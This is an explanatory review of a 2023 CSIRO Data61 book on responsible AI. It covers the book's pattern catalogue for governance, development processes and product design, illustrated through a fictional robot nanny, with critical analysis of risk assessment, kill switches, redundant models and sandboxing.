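# Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems (Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu, 2023)

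## What problem does the book set out to solve?

*Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) is a handbook for organisations that build, buy or run artificial intelligence. Its authors, Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu, Jon Whittle and Xiwei Xu, worked at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. They use "responsible AI" (RAI) to mean developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society while limiting harm. Nearly a hundred sets of ethical principles for AI already existed. The book is about how to operationalise such principles, which means turning them into practices that a board member or a programmer can carry out and that somebody else can check.

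The book treats ethics largely as a matter of designing and running systems well. Lu, Zhu and Xu work on software architecture, the overall design of a software system and its parts. When the book appeared, Whittle was director of Data61 and Zhu was a research director there, according to CSIRO's *Responsible AI* page. Lu led the responsible AI science team and Xu led the software systems research group.

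Addison-Wesley, a Pearson imprint, published the book on 8 December 2023 with a 2024 copyright date. The publisher's shop page, InformIT's *Responsible AI* (2024), lists it at 320 pages and includes technologists, decision-makers, students and users among the intended readers. The book has four parts and an appendix. Part I introduces the subject. Part II, by far the longest at about 160 pages, is a catalogue of practices. Part III has chapters on the telecoms company Telstra, on Reejig, which sells AI for managing talent, and on diversity and inclusion. Part IV is a single chapter on the future. The authors wrote most of the text between mid-2022 and mid-2023, according to the start of that chapter, *The Future of Responsible AI*.

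### Too general and too narrow

The book's blurb on CSIRO's site describes ethical guidelines as too "high-level" to put into practice and algorithmic fixes as too "low-level" to be enough. The four authors and two Data61 colleagues, Didar Zowghi and Aurelie Jacquet, argue this at more length in a survey paper, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). The survey covers much the same practices as Part II of the book, sometimes under other names (an "ethics committee" in the paper is an "RAI risk committee" in the book).

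Lu and colleagues grant that principles are useful because they do not depend on a particular technology, go out of date slowly and leave room for interpretation. But without guidance on practice, principles leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". The survey's example is the principle of human-centred values. A team that fully accepts it still has to work out how to design for it, implement it and monitor it throughout a system's life.

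The list the authors work from is the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), which they take as close enough to the many similar lists around the world. The eight principles are:

1. human, societal and environmental wellbeing
2. human-centred values
3. fairness
4. privacy protection and security
5. reliability and safety
6. transparency and explainability
7. contestability, meaning that people can challenge what a system does to them
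8. accountability

Computerworld reported that Data61 launched the discussion paper that proposed a first set of eight principles, so the complaint about principles comes from people at an institution that helped to write them.

The government has since taken a similar approach. Its *Guidance for AI adoption*, published in October 2025, develops the principles into six practices, including deciding who is accountable and testing and monitoring systems. In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey cited by the law firm Maddocks, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but 29% had implemented responsible practices. This continuing gap fits the authors' diagnosis that the principles are too vague, but doesn't prove it, since cost or indifference would produce the same gap.

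Technical fixes to models have the opposite fault. Some principles, such as privacy and fairness, have formal mathematical definitions, and researchers can prove that an algorithm satisfies them. *AI and Ethics* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier chapter by the book's authors and Guido Governatori, describes methods of this kind that adjust the training data, the learning process, the finished model or its outputs. Zhu and colleagues object that these methods cover only a few principles, are hard to explain to people without mathematical training, and have no link to the way teams design software. The survey supports this with a list of the responsible AI tools that Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon offer. IBM's seven tools, for instance, deal with explainability, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and reliability, but none addresses contestability, human-centred values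 or wellbeing.

A model is also only one part of the system people use. The system includes data feeds, ordinary software, suppliers' components, operators and the organisation itself, and Lu and colleagues hold that harm can arise in any of these and at any stage of development. Zhu gives the clearest example in an opinion article, *Connecting principles and practice* (2023). If an agency automates its debt-collection letters, the software may make fewer errors per letter than the staff did but still do more harm, because it can send many more letters. If the error rate halves and the agency sends ten times as many letters, five times as many people get a wrong demand. Improving the model further would help a little, but a process for contesting letters that could keep up with the volume would help more, and that process is outside the model.

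Zhu, Xu and colleagues also argue that no fix at design time could be complete, because an AI system solves problems with some autonomy and its makers therefore cannot write down every goal, side effect and constraint in advance. They conclude that mathematical guarantees need support from practices that continue after release, such as monitoring.

### Robbie the robot nanny

Chapter 2, "Operationalizing Responsible AI", makes the same case through a thought experiment. The authors borrow Robbie, a robot nanny that cannot speak, from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. In the story, Robbie has looked after a girl called Gloria for two years without incident, but her mother, Mrs. Weston, begins to fear that it will "go crazy" and sends it back to its manufacturer, US Robots. On a visit to the factory, Gloria runs into the path of a tractor, Robbie saves her, and the family takes the robot home. The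 authors ask what US Robots would have to do to build such a product responsibly today.

Asimov's company already has principles, the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm a human or allow a human to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The chapter compares these laws with the eight Australian principles and gives an example of how Robbie or its maker might breach each of the eight.

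| Principle | What it asks for | Possible breach | Do the Three Laws cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Benefit to individuals, society and the environment | A child becomes psychologically dependent on Robbie | Partly: physical safety only |
| Human-centred values | Respect for rights, diversity and autonomy | Robbie does not encourage children to assert their freedom of speech | No |
| Fairness | Inclusion and no unfair discrimination | Robbie treats children from different backgrounds differently | No |
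| Privacy and security | Respect for privacy rights and secure data | Robbie passes a child's data to the company | No |
| Reliability and safety | Reliable operation for the intended purpose | A malfunction stops Robbie from rescuing Gloria | Partly: malfunctions not addressed |
| Transparency and explainability | People can find out when AI affects them or deals with them | Robbie hides its cheating at hide-and-seek from Mrs. Weston | Partly: only if someone asks |
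| Contestability | A timely way to challenge uses and outcomes | Mrs. Weston cannot change how Robbie teaches Gloria | Partly: only if someone asks |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the system, with human oversight | US Robots lacks procedures to ensure that Robbie follows the laws | No |

The book rates four principles as partly covered and four as not covered at all. Some of the "partly" ratings are generous. Transparency gets one because the second law would oblige Robbie to explain itself on request, even though Robbie cannot talk.

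The comparison shows that the Three Laws are narrow, but fictional laws are an easy target. It gives less support to the claim that principles are hard to act on, because the eight principles cover far more ground and still do not tell an engineer what to build. The chapter makes that point later, when a working group at US Robots finds the company's idea of AI ethics too vague to measure and asks for requirements that someone can verify. The chapter also supports its argument about the wider system by listing 14 groups with a part to play, from the company board, government and parent groups to data scientists and suppliers. Only three of them contribute mainly to the product itself.

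The chapter presents the problem as less new than one might expect. The authors call responsible AI "no different to any complex systems engineering task", comparable to building skyscrapers and aircraft, except that AI moves fast and rigorous practices have yet to catch up. This is hard to reconcile with *AI and Ethics*, where they treat autonomy and incomplete specification as peculiar to AI, and with Zhu's article, which adds scale and opacity. The disagreement matters because methods from aviation should carry over in time if speed is the only difference, but some may not if nobody can fully specify an AI system.

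### What a pattern records

The authors' answer to the gap is the pattern. In software engineering a pattern is a reusable solution to a problem that keeps recurring in a given context. Theirs come in three groups: governance patterns for rules and oversight (the book labels these G), process patterns for stages of development (P), and product patterns that engineers build into the system (D). The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, uses one template for all of them, with entries for:

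- summary, type and objective
- target users, impacted stakeholders and relevant principles
- context, problem and solution
- consequences, related patterns and known uses

The "trust mark", a governance pattern that the survey describes briefly, is an example. The context is a market in which consumers know little about AI, and the problem is that they lack confidence in it. The solution is a seal of endorsement that anyone can understand, which helps small companies without a reputation. The drawback is that consumers may not believe a system with the seal behaves any better than one without it. The known uses are three marks in Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. All three concern the handling of data, so they are precedents for an AI trust mark more than examples of one.

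A trust mark also raises the question of how trust relates to trustworthiness, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues distinguish the two. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, visible in its code, data and design or in the process that produced it, and trust is someone's estimate of that property. Following earlier work by Bauer, they define trust as person A's subjective estimate, made now, of the probability that B, here the AI system, will later behave as A prefers. They answer the objection that people either trust a thing or do not by saying that a threshold on the probability gives the same result.

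The estimate can be too high or too low. Gloria and her mother live with the same robot for two years and reach opposite conclusions. The authors trace such gaps to people's numeracy, their earlier beliefs and experiences, their preferences about behaviour and evidence, and the part of the system's behaviour they can see. Each principle therefore raises two questions. For contestability, these are whether a timely process for challenging decisions exists, and whether people believe it exists and think trustworthy people run it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) makes the related point that people may be judging those responsible for an AI system rather than the system itself.

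The stated aim in *AI and Ethics* is to bring users' estimates of a system's trustworthiness closer to the truth. By that standard, a user who distrusts a bad system counts as a success. The survey's opening pages put more emphasis on responsible AI as the key to wider adoption. The two aims diverge whenever a system does not deserve its users' confidence.

### Where the patterns came from

Lu and colleagues collected the patterns through a multivocal literature review, which systematically covers company and government material ("grey" literature) as well as academic papers. They searched five academic sources and the first ten pages of Google results, combining terms for AI, responsibility and solutions. They drew many of the responsibility terms from the eight principles. They also followed citations from a starting set, which contained each academic source's most-cited paper on responsible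 AI in general and on each principle, where one existed. The searches ran to 31 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They kept 205 academic items and 69 grey ones.

To qualify, a scientific paper or industry article had to present a governance, process or design solution for responsible AI, or a tool for building responsible systems. The team left out anything that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithm-level techniques. It also left out work in languages other than English, theses, tutorials, editorials, books, and conference papers with a fuller journal version. The first two exclusions build the authors' thesis into the sample. Whatever the catalogue shows, it cannot show that system-level practices do better than algorithmic ones, because the review set purely algorithmic work aside before it began to compare anything. (The book makes some room for it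 again in chapter 8, on techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability.)

The team counted each company's material as one item of grey literature. For example, it found 13 tools and solutions on Microsoft's website, but counted Microsoft once and recorded a few patterns from it. This keeps a company that publishes a lot from dominating the count, but it also means that one of the 69 items can cover several documents.

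The review method gives little support for the phrase "best practices" in the book's subtitle. The review's question was "What responsible AI solutions can be identified?", and a practice entered the catalogue because somebody had proposed or used it. "Best" implies a comparison of results, which the review did not measure. For example, in the survey's entry on diverse teams, Lu and colleagues write that a diverse project team can "effectively eliminate bias". They list diversity programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta as known uses, but don't connect any of them to a measured fall in bias.

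Better evidence may have been hard to find. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024), a review of how researchers test such tools, found that evaluations tend to focus on usability, while several publications left effectiveness in practice to future work. A usable tool may not be effective. The evaluators of one automated tool conceded that it saved users time but might reduce their understanding.

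The authors' reply is that a pattern also records its drawbacks, its costs and the contexts that suit it, which Zhu contrasts with "merely touting best practices as universally beneficial". This is an advantage over a checklist, though it makes "Best Practices" an odd choice for the subtitle. But recording drawbacks does not show that a pattern works, since they come from the same reading and judgement as the benefits. Chapter 2 also does not give its own example the same scrutiny. The authors concede in its summary that Robbie's story is idealised and leaves out what the measures would cost. In the survey, Lu and colleagues planned to validate the catalogue's "utility, usability and effectiveness" in industrial projects.

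## How does the book tell organisations to govern and develop AI?

According to its table of contents, the book covers governance patterns in chapter 4 and process patterns in chapter 5. The catalogue website and the survey paper describe patterns of both kinds one by one. In chapter 2 of the book, the fictional company US Robots chooses from these patterns before it builds Robbie.

### Three levels of governance

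In the survey, Lu and colleagues divide governance into three levels, a structure they take from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. The catalogue website has eight patterns at each level.

| Level | Who uses the patterns | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Regulators, consumer advocates and others who set or enforce policy | Law and regulation; maturity model; certification; regulatory sandbox (a small trial under relaxed rules); building code (compulsory minimum requirements before launch); independent oversight; trust mark; standard |
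| Organisation | Boards, executives and managers | Leadership commitment; risk committee; code for RAI; risk assessment; training; role-level accountability contract; bill of materials; standardised reporting |
| Team | Managers, designers, developers and testers on a project | Agile development adapted to cover ethics; close joint work between AI developers and other programmers; diverse team; consultation with the people affected; documents kept up to date from templates; verifiable claims about the system; failure mode and effects analysis; fault tree analysis |

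The labels in chapter 2 fit this order, with the risk committee tenth (G.10) and the bill of materials fifteenth (G.15). The levels exist because a regulator, a director and a programmer can each do different things about the same risk. Zhu likewise says that boards and engineers need different concrete practices.

A company cannot put most of the industry patterns in place by itself, but it can submit to them. Certification, for instance, is meant to help outsiders tell whether a supplier behaves responsibly. A trusted third party assesses systems, development processes, people or organisations, and certifies those that meet stated criteria. The criteria may be legal requirements or voluntary principles, so two certificates can mean very different things. CSIRO's *RAI Certification* lists drawbacks including inconsistent programmes, forgery, cost and certifiers that people don't trust. The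 known uses vary. Malta has a national scheme for AI systems, and CertifyAI awards four grades from basic to platinum, but DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software in general, and the example from Queen's University is an executive course.

Under independent oversight, outside experts review the plans for an AI system, monitor the system and analyse its failures and near misses. According to CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, the reviewers may have conflicts of interest, and qualified people are hard to find in new areas of AI. Lu and colleagues give two American examples in the survey: the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every civil aviation accident, and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises on AI. The survey gives no example of a body that investigates AI accidents.

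### What Robbie's board decides

In chapter 2, the chief executive of US Robots proposes a robot nanny and the board thinks about what could go wrong. Robbie could step on a child with a heavy metal foot. A child could become emotionally dependent on it, or its vision system could miss a dangerous object. The board then orders four measures:

- **G.12, risk assessment.** Starting from the eight principles, the company imagines what could go wrong, and the board agrees on a likelihood, a severity and possible remedies for each risk.
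- **G.13, training.** Everyone on the project takes mandatory ethics training, because new graduates may know little about social impacts and long-serving staff may know little about recent AI.
- **G.10, risk committee.** A subcommittee of the board oversees the project.
- **G.15, bill of materials.** Components bought from other companies must pass an evaluation before US Robots considers using them.

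When the chief executive asks whether the plan is enough, nobody can think of anything else. The chair takes that as a reason for caution and asks for an independent expert review of it, followed by quarterly reviews at board meetings.

CSIRO's *RAI Risk Committee* pattern describes a body that approves and monitors AI projects, with members who know ethics, law, AI, software engineering and the field of use. To limit conflicts of interest, CSIRO suggests at least one external member or a fully external committee. In the survey, Lu and colleagues name Adobe and Sony as companies that have such committees. US Robots changes the pattern by drawing its members only from the board. This keeps the directors accountable, but they find that they lack expertise in ethics, so they delay the project until they have recruited a new director to chair the committee. The story doesn't mention any engineers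 on the committee. CSIRO also warns that an organisation without the right expertise may have to rely on its ordinary risk managers.

The committee depends on the risk assessment. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment* recommends that a company work with developers and likely buyers to extend its existing IT risk framework or design a new one. The clearest known use is in New South Wales, where the state government requires its agencies to put the AI systems they develop through an assurance framework. CSIRO warns that ratings can be subjective, that organisations often assess a system only once, and that the assessment can take attention and money away from reducing the risks.

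Robbie illustrates the first drawback. Suppose the board scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, both on a scale of 1 to 5. One director rates emotional dependency 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, scoring it 8. Another agrees about severity but rates likelihood 4, scoring it 16. Nobody has sold a robot nanny before, so there is no record to show which rating is right. CSIRO's remedy is to use concrete metrics, but these help only where there is something to measure.

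Data61 researchers have built a tool for this step. The first version, *QB4AIRA* (2023), collected questions from five frameworks: the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the New South Wales framework, Microsoft's impact assessment guide and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Question Bank*, present a later version with 245 questions in 26 risk categories and apply it in case studies. Lu, Zhu and Whittle co-wrote that paper. With a shared list, two assessors answer the same questions, and neither can overlook contestability. But they still have to judge for themselves how likely dependency is, and, as Lee and colleagues recognise, using the list may become a box-ticking exercise.

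CSIRO also has a framework that scores government AI systems in layers rather than with a single score. One layer checks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. Another calculates a cumulative score and compares it with the earlier results, where a mismatch indicates an unusual case. This should catch some risks that an average would hide, though people still have to supply the inputs.

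### A list that engineers have to maintain

The bill of materials is the clearest example of how the patterns depend on one another. A company that builds an AI system from other people's components needs to know what is in it. CSIRO's *RAI Bill of Materials* lists the minimum contents as each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies, plus the record's author and a timestamp. That minimum comes from 2021 US government guidance. An update published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) adds ten fields, including the component's licence, a hash (a digital fingerprint that exposes tampering) and the name of the tool that produced the list. CSIRO notes that the list's accuracy depends on this tool.

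Management can demand this list, but engineers have to build the registry that holds it. The book treats the registry as a separate product pattern, D.1. If US Robots retrains Robbie's vision model every month and nobody updates the registry, the board's information is out of date within a month. CSIRO counts keeping the registry up to date as a cost.

The board also wants an evaluation of every purchased component, including how the components interact, which such a list cannot provide. A record of names and versions would help US Robots find every robot that contains a faulty vision module, but it would not reveal the fault. In the survey, Lu and colleagues suggest attaching documents about how each model performs and where its data came from. That would help if the supplier has done the tests. All three known uses on CSIRO's page (Dependency-Track, SPDX and CycloneDX) are tools or standards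 for software in general.

### Two ways to look for failures

At team level, two of the patterns are old methods from safety engineering. They work in opposite directions.

Failure mode and effects analysis works from the bottom up: the team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, then works out the causes and effects. For Robbie, the team might record that the camera does not recognise a tractor because the training images included none, so Robbie does not move Gloria out of the way. The team then looks for ways to make each failure rarer, less harmful or easier to detect. According to CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military introduced the method in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

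Fault tree analysis starts with one unwanted event at the top, such as "Robbie fails to rescue Gloria". The team works down through the events that could lead to it and joins them with logical gates. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, such as a blind camera or a jammed motor. An AND gate means that several things must fail together, such as the main camera and its backup. Bell Laboratories first used the method in 1962 on a missile launch system, and Boeing used it for civil aircraft from 1966, according to CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*.

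CSIRO's account of the first method is inconsistent. It lists as a benefit that the analysis "ensures that ethical failures are prevented" by covering all possible risks, and as a drawback that it cannot detect complex failures of the whole system. The drawback is easier to believe. Fault trees can show how failures combine, but each tree covers only one top event, large trees become unwieldy, and the method can hardly represent time. That last limit matters for Robbie because fault trees suit a failure like a missed tractor better than a child's growing dependence over two years. The known uses of both methods are in weapons, cars and aircraft, so they support the methods' value for physical safety much more than for fairness or autonomy.

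### From requirements to operation

The survey arranges 17 process patterns by stage of development. Chapter 2's labels follow the same order, from P.2 for verifiable requirements to P.16 for continuing risk assessment.

| Stage | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Requirements | AI suitability assessment; verifiable requirement; data requirements for the whole life of the data; user story |
| Design | Multi-level co-architecting (planning AI and ordinary components together); envisioning cards (prompts about people, values and long-term effects); design modelling; system-level simulation; interface for explainable AI |
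| Implementation | Governance of APIs (checking the interfaces between programs for ethical problems); governance via APIs (offering a risky model only as an online service, to control its use); construction with reuse |
| Testing | Acceptance testing; ethical assessment of test cases |
| Operation | Continuous deployment, for example to a few users first; extensible, adaptive and dynamic risk assessment; multi-level co-versioning (tracking which versions of data, model and software belong together) |

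The first pattern is to assess whether the system should use AI. CSIRO's *AI Suitability Assessment* advises teams to consider the purpose, the available data and the possible outcomes, since a simple rule may be cheaper, more predictable and easier to explain. An assessment takes time, and a team may lack the expertise for it. Google's *PAIR Guidebook*, a known use of the pattern, includes the same question.

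US Robots skips this step. Its board asks what could go wrong with a robot nanny, then approves the idea. Only afterwards do the chief executive, the vice-president for ethics and the chief operating officer set up a working group, whose task is to decide how to build Robbie. Its recommendations include:

- **P.2:** turn the principles into requirements that someone can verify.
- **P.3:** manage data from collection onwards, so that Robbie treats children from different cultures equally.
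- **P.7:** consider the requirements throughout design. The survey's methods for this include diagrams of the states a system can enter, which help designers find the dangerous ones.
- **P.8:** run what-if scenarios in a simulator and measure how often Robbie meets the requirements.
- **P.16:** repeat the risk assessment at all levels of development.

The group also wants to reuse components that meet the company's standards and to test Robbie's interfaces for privacy leaks. The board questions the plan closely, improves it and adds another quarterly review.

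Simulation lets US Robots find some failures before a child encounters them. But a simulator depends on its makers' assumptions, and one built for a particular use may not suit another, as CSIRO's *System-Level RAI Simulation* acknowledges. The known uses all involve self-driving vehicles, where engineers can model roads and braking distances. The company could probably simulate Gloria running in front of a tractor, but it would need a good model of a child to simulate her becoming dependent on Robbie.

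### How transparency becomes a test

The working group's first recommendation addresses the book's central complaint, that principles are too vague to act on. Using transparency as its example, the group proposes requiring that Robbie come with an app in which parents can review all its interactions with their children. The group claims only that this would partially satisfy the principle.

Under CSIRO's *RAI User Story*, the next step is to write the requirement from a user's point of view and add it to the team's list of work. Mrs. Weston's story might read, "As a parent, I want to see everything Robbie did with my daughter, so that I can object." The story needs acceptance criteria, which the team turns into tests. CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* describes these tests as a contract between the customer and the developers.

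Chapter 2 stops before this point, so the following criterion is only an illustration. Testers stage 1,000 interactions, some while Robbie is offline. To pass, the app must show every one, with the right time and a correct description, within ten minutes of Robbie reconnecting.

That is much better than "be transparent", because two people who disagree about ethics can still agree on whether Robbie passed. But an app that lost 0.3% of entries at random would still pass about one time in twenty, and a family with 200 interactions a day would be missing about four entries a week. No sample can prove that the app keeps every entry, so the company would have to keep checking after release.

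Deciding what the entries should contain is harder. The book's table lists Robbie hiding its cheating at hide-and-seek as a breach of transparency. An app that recorded "played hide-and-seek, 3:10 to 3:25" could pass the test without revealing the cheating. The team could require more detail, but a fuller log would also record more of a child's life, and the same table counts passing a child's data to the company as a breach of privacy. Gloria might also object, but a parent wrote the user story. CSIRO warns that user stories can reflect their writers' biases and that acceptance tests can't cover every concern. In the survey, Lu and colleagues observe that developers usually handle such conflicts between principles by following one and overriding the other.

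Lu and colleagues tell organisations to revise or remove requirements that nobody can check. This keeps empty promises out of a specification, but they admit that human-centred values are hard to validate with numbers, so a team in a hurry may drop the requirements about those values. They objected to algorithmic fixes because such fixes cover only the principles that suit mathematics. Requiring everything to be verifiable also favours those principles, though less strongly, because the check can be a person's judgement.

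Continuing risk assessment is supposed to catch what the tests miss. In the survey, Lu and colleagues criticise "done-once-and-forget" assessments, such as Canada's tool, which look at an algorithm at a single step of development. The question bank draws on that same tool, so even good questions will not fix the problem unless a team asks them repeatedly. Their version of assessment continues for as long as the system runs, and it adapts to the culture and field of use. A team can respond to a risk by making the harm less frequent, making it smaller or preparing a better response. For Robbie, continuing assessment could mean checking every few months whether children were becoming dependent. The team would still need some way to tell, and Lu and colleagues again list as the drawback that some values are hard to measure.

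### Costs, laws and standards

In the book's story, US Robots recruits a director, trains everyone on the project and spends months on its processes before development starts, which frustrates some staff. The authors admit at the end of chapter 2 that the story doesn't add up the cost of this work, and say companies may have to weigh that cost against getting a product to market. They expect responsibility to become a competitive advantage as public and government opinion changes, but give no figures.

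Law can change that calculation. The website maps the catalogue to the EU AI Act, a binding law that places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and to ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Both were unfinished when Lu and colleagues searched the literature for the survey. ISO published the standard in December 2023, the same month as the book, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024, with duties that take effect in stages.

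CSIRO links most of the patterns described above to both the Act and the standard. It links certification only to the Act, and suitability assessments and user stories only to the standard. Each pattern's page names the Act or the standard as a whole, and a separate table contains the mapping. These links can help a compliance officer decide where to start, but following a linked pattern does not by itself satisfy a legal duty.

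## How does the book tell engineers to design an AI system?

After months of planning, Robbie's product manager and project manager choose which of the product patterns in chapter 6 to build into the robot. In the survey, Lu and colleagues sort these patterns into three layers.

| Layer | What it does | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Produces the components and records their origin | Bill of materials registry; verifiable credential; co-versioning registry; federated learner |
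| System | Is the product in use, with AI and ordinary components | AI mode switcher; multi-model decision-maker; homogeneous redundancy (identical components side by side) |
| Operation infrastructure | Monitors the system and sends back what it finds | Continuous validator; sandbox; knowledge base of laws and guidelines; digital twin (a simulated copy of the system); incentive registry (a record of rewards for good behaviour); black box; global-view auditor |

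A model's output has no effect until ordinary software acts on it. Robbie's vision model can label an object as a tractor, but other software has to move the robot. Engineers can therefore put a check between the model and that software without changing the model.

The labels in chapter 2 match the order of the table, with the registry first (D.1) and the sandbox ninth (D.9). US Robots picks four of the 14 patterns: D.1, D.5, D.6 and D.9.

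### Tracing the parts

In chapter 2, the product manager wants the bill of materials registry (D.1) to provide the list that the board demanded and also to help ensure that every external component meets "the same high standards".

A verifiable credential comes closer to establishing that than a list of names and versions does. An organisation that people trust signs a digital statement that a component, a developer or an operator meets certain requirements, and anyone can check the signature. The signature shows who issued the statement and whether somebody has altered it, but not how good the assessment was. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, also warn that people may set up a credential once and never revisit it. If a supplier retrains Robbie's vision model, for example, the old credential no longer describes the model in the robot.

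To prevent tampering, the authors suggest keeping the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change. However, this also makes false entries hard to change. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) identifies four gaps that still limit how usable and reliable bills of materials are.

The co-versioning registry records which versions belong together, from the data to the finished software. If Robbie fails to recognise a tractor, an engineer can look up the robot's software version, find the vision model inside it, and then find the data used to train that model. The registry also shows which other models were trained on that data. The drawback is added complexity, because each retraining creates entries at several levels.

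A federated learner trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. US Robots would send the current model to each robot, which would train it on data from its own home and send back only the changes to the model. A central server would combine these changes into a new version for the next round. Chapter 2 doesn't give Robbie this feature, although it would help with one of the breaches in the chapter's table, in which Robbie passes a child's data to the company.

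Lu and colleagues list sampling bias and slower performance as drawbacks of the method. The changes that a robot sends back can still reveal something about the data. The company also can't look through pictures that never leave people's homes, so it would find it harder to notice that none of them shows a tractor.

### The kill switch

The project manager worries that something outside the team's control may go wrong even if everybody follows the process, and asks for both onboard and remote kill switches for the robot. The switches should be able to shut down different parts of the AI separately.

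The AI mode switcher (D.5) lets people turn an AI component on and off while the system runs. A kill switch is one form of it. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* also includes less drastic controls. A person can approve or override a decision before the system carries it out. A built-in guard can restrict the AI to certain conditions; for example, Robbie might look after children only indoors. There is also a channel for reporting bad decisions and near misses.

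Another control, the fallback, returns the system to its state before a decision. It can undo a software change to a file, but it is less useful after a physical injury, such as when a heavy robot steps on a child's foot.

CSIRO warns that a mode switcher may cause problems in systems that must react almost instantly. The switcher's known uses are Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo cars with safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus that switches to manual when the staff member on board brakes. As CSIRO describes them, all three have somebody in the vehicle who can take over. Robbie is a nanny, so the nearest adult may be at work and unable to take over in person. A remote switch helps only if the robot is online and somebody is watching, and the company would have to secure it against intruders.

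### Three models that have to agree

The product manager also wants several models to run in parallel whenever there is even a remote chance that Robbie could endanger a child (D.6). Robbie should make a critical decision only if all the models agree. The project manager proposes also activating a kill switch when the models disagree. In the survey, Lu and colleagues also mention taking a majority vote or leaving the final decision to a person.

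The chapter gives no error rates, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose Robbie has three models, each wrong on 1% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. They disagree on nearly all of the remaining 3%.

| Rule | Wrong decisions per million | Stops per million |
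|---|---|---|
| Follow one model | 10,000 | 0 |
| Follow the majority of three | 298 | 0 |
| Act only if all three agree, otherwise stop | 1 | 29,700 |

If Robbie made 1,000 such decisions a day, it would stop about 30 times a day. In 99% of those stops, two of the three models would have been right. Compared with a majority vote, the stricter rule causes 100 stops for every wrong decision it prevents.

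The one-in-a-million figure also depends heavily on the models making errors independently. If suppliers trained all three on the same pictures, and none of the pictures shows a tractor, all three may miss a tractor and agree that the way is clear. Suppose one in ten of each model's errors comes from a shared gap like this. All three are then wrong together about once in a thousand decisions, a thousand times as often as before. The rate of disagreement falls only from 3.0% to 2.7%, so the company wouldn't discover the problem by counting stops.

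Lu and colleagues suggest using different algorithms for visual perception. That helps with errors caused by an algorithm, but not with gaps in training data that the algorithms share. US Robots would do better to vary the data and sensors too, and could use the co-versioning registry to check whether two models share data.

Homogeneous redundancy, which duplicates identical components, protects even less against shared errors. A second brake controller is useful when the first one breaks, and Waymo duplicates braking and steering systems. But Lu and colleagues also recommend using identical AI components to protect against one that makes unethical decisions. Given the same input, two copies of a model will normally make the same mistake.

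Nobody at US Robots mentions that shutting down can also be dangerous. Suppose two of the models detect the tractor heading for Gloria and the third doesn't. Under the project manager's rule, Robbie would shut down and leave Gloria in the tractor's path. Robbie could also shut down while carrying a child downstairs.

A better design would choose a default for each kind of action. If the models disagree about whether to hand a child a pair of scissors, Robbie should do nothing. If they disagree about whether a tractor is a danger, Robbie should probably act on a single warning, because an unnecessary rescue usually does less harm than a missed one.

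### After release

US Robots expects to add features once Robbie is in people's homes, if only to fix faults without a recall. The managers decide to quarantine each new feature from critical AI components, wherever possible, until they have fully tested it in the field (D.9).

In the sandbox pattern, a component runs in an emulated environment without access to the rest of the system. The team sets the maximum acceptable probability of breaking a requirement, and a watchdog limits how long the component runs. In the survey's example, new vision software runs for only five minutes at a time, on bridges built for self-driving vehicles.

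Setting such a limit is easier than showing that a feature meets it. If US Robots tolerated one violation in 1,000 uses, it would need about 3,000 trials without a violation to be 95% confident that the feature met this limit, and the trials would have to resemble real use. For a limit of one in a million, it would need about three million trials. In *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, Lu and colleagues write that a sandbox can slow a system down and doesn't suit every case.

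Isolation also conflicts with testing in the field. The team could safely feed live camera images to a new feature and record what it would have done, but this can't show how a child would respond. To find that out, the team eventually has to connect the feature to the robot.

The continuous validator compares the system's results with its requirements at intervals the team chooses. When a preset condition occurs, such as too many missed objects, it alerts the team to rebuild the model. Known uses include tools from Amazon and Qualdo that monitor changes in bias, data quality or a model's behaviour. A validator could check every night whether Robbie's parent app had missed an interaction. Lu and colleagues list one drawback, which is that the method may not suit all ethical risks. Emotional dependency is again hard to validate.

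The black box, named after the flight recorder, stores what the sensors detected, the system's internal state, what the system and its operator did, and the effects, with times and locations. After an accident, investigators could see whether Robbie's motor jammed or its camera missed the tractor. One known use, the RoboTIPS project, is close to this example because it aims to develop such a recorder for social robots.

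Somebody still has to decide what to record and where to keep it. Lu and colleagues list the risk to privacy as the drawback. They suggest a log that nobody can alter, which protects the evidence but makes it hard to delete a child's data.

Records from two machines may conflict. Robbie's might show no tractor, while the tractor's sensors registered a child three metres ahead. A global-view auditor collects data from all the systems involved, looks for discrepancies and can warn whichever system is wrong. CSIRO's *Global View Auditor* lists slower processing as the drawback, which matters if the warning is needed to prevent a collision.

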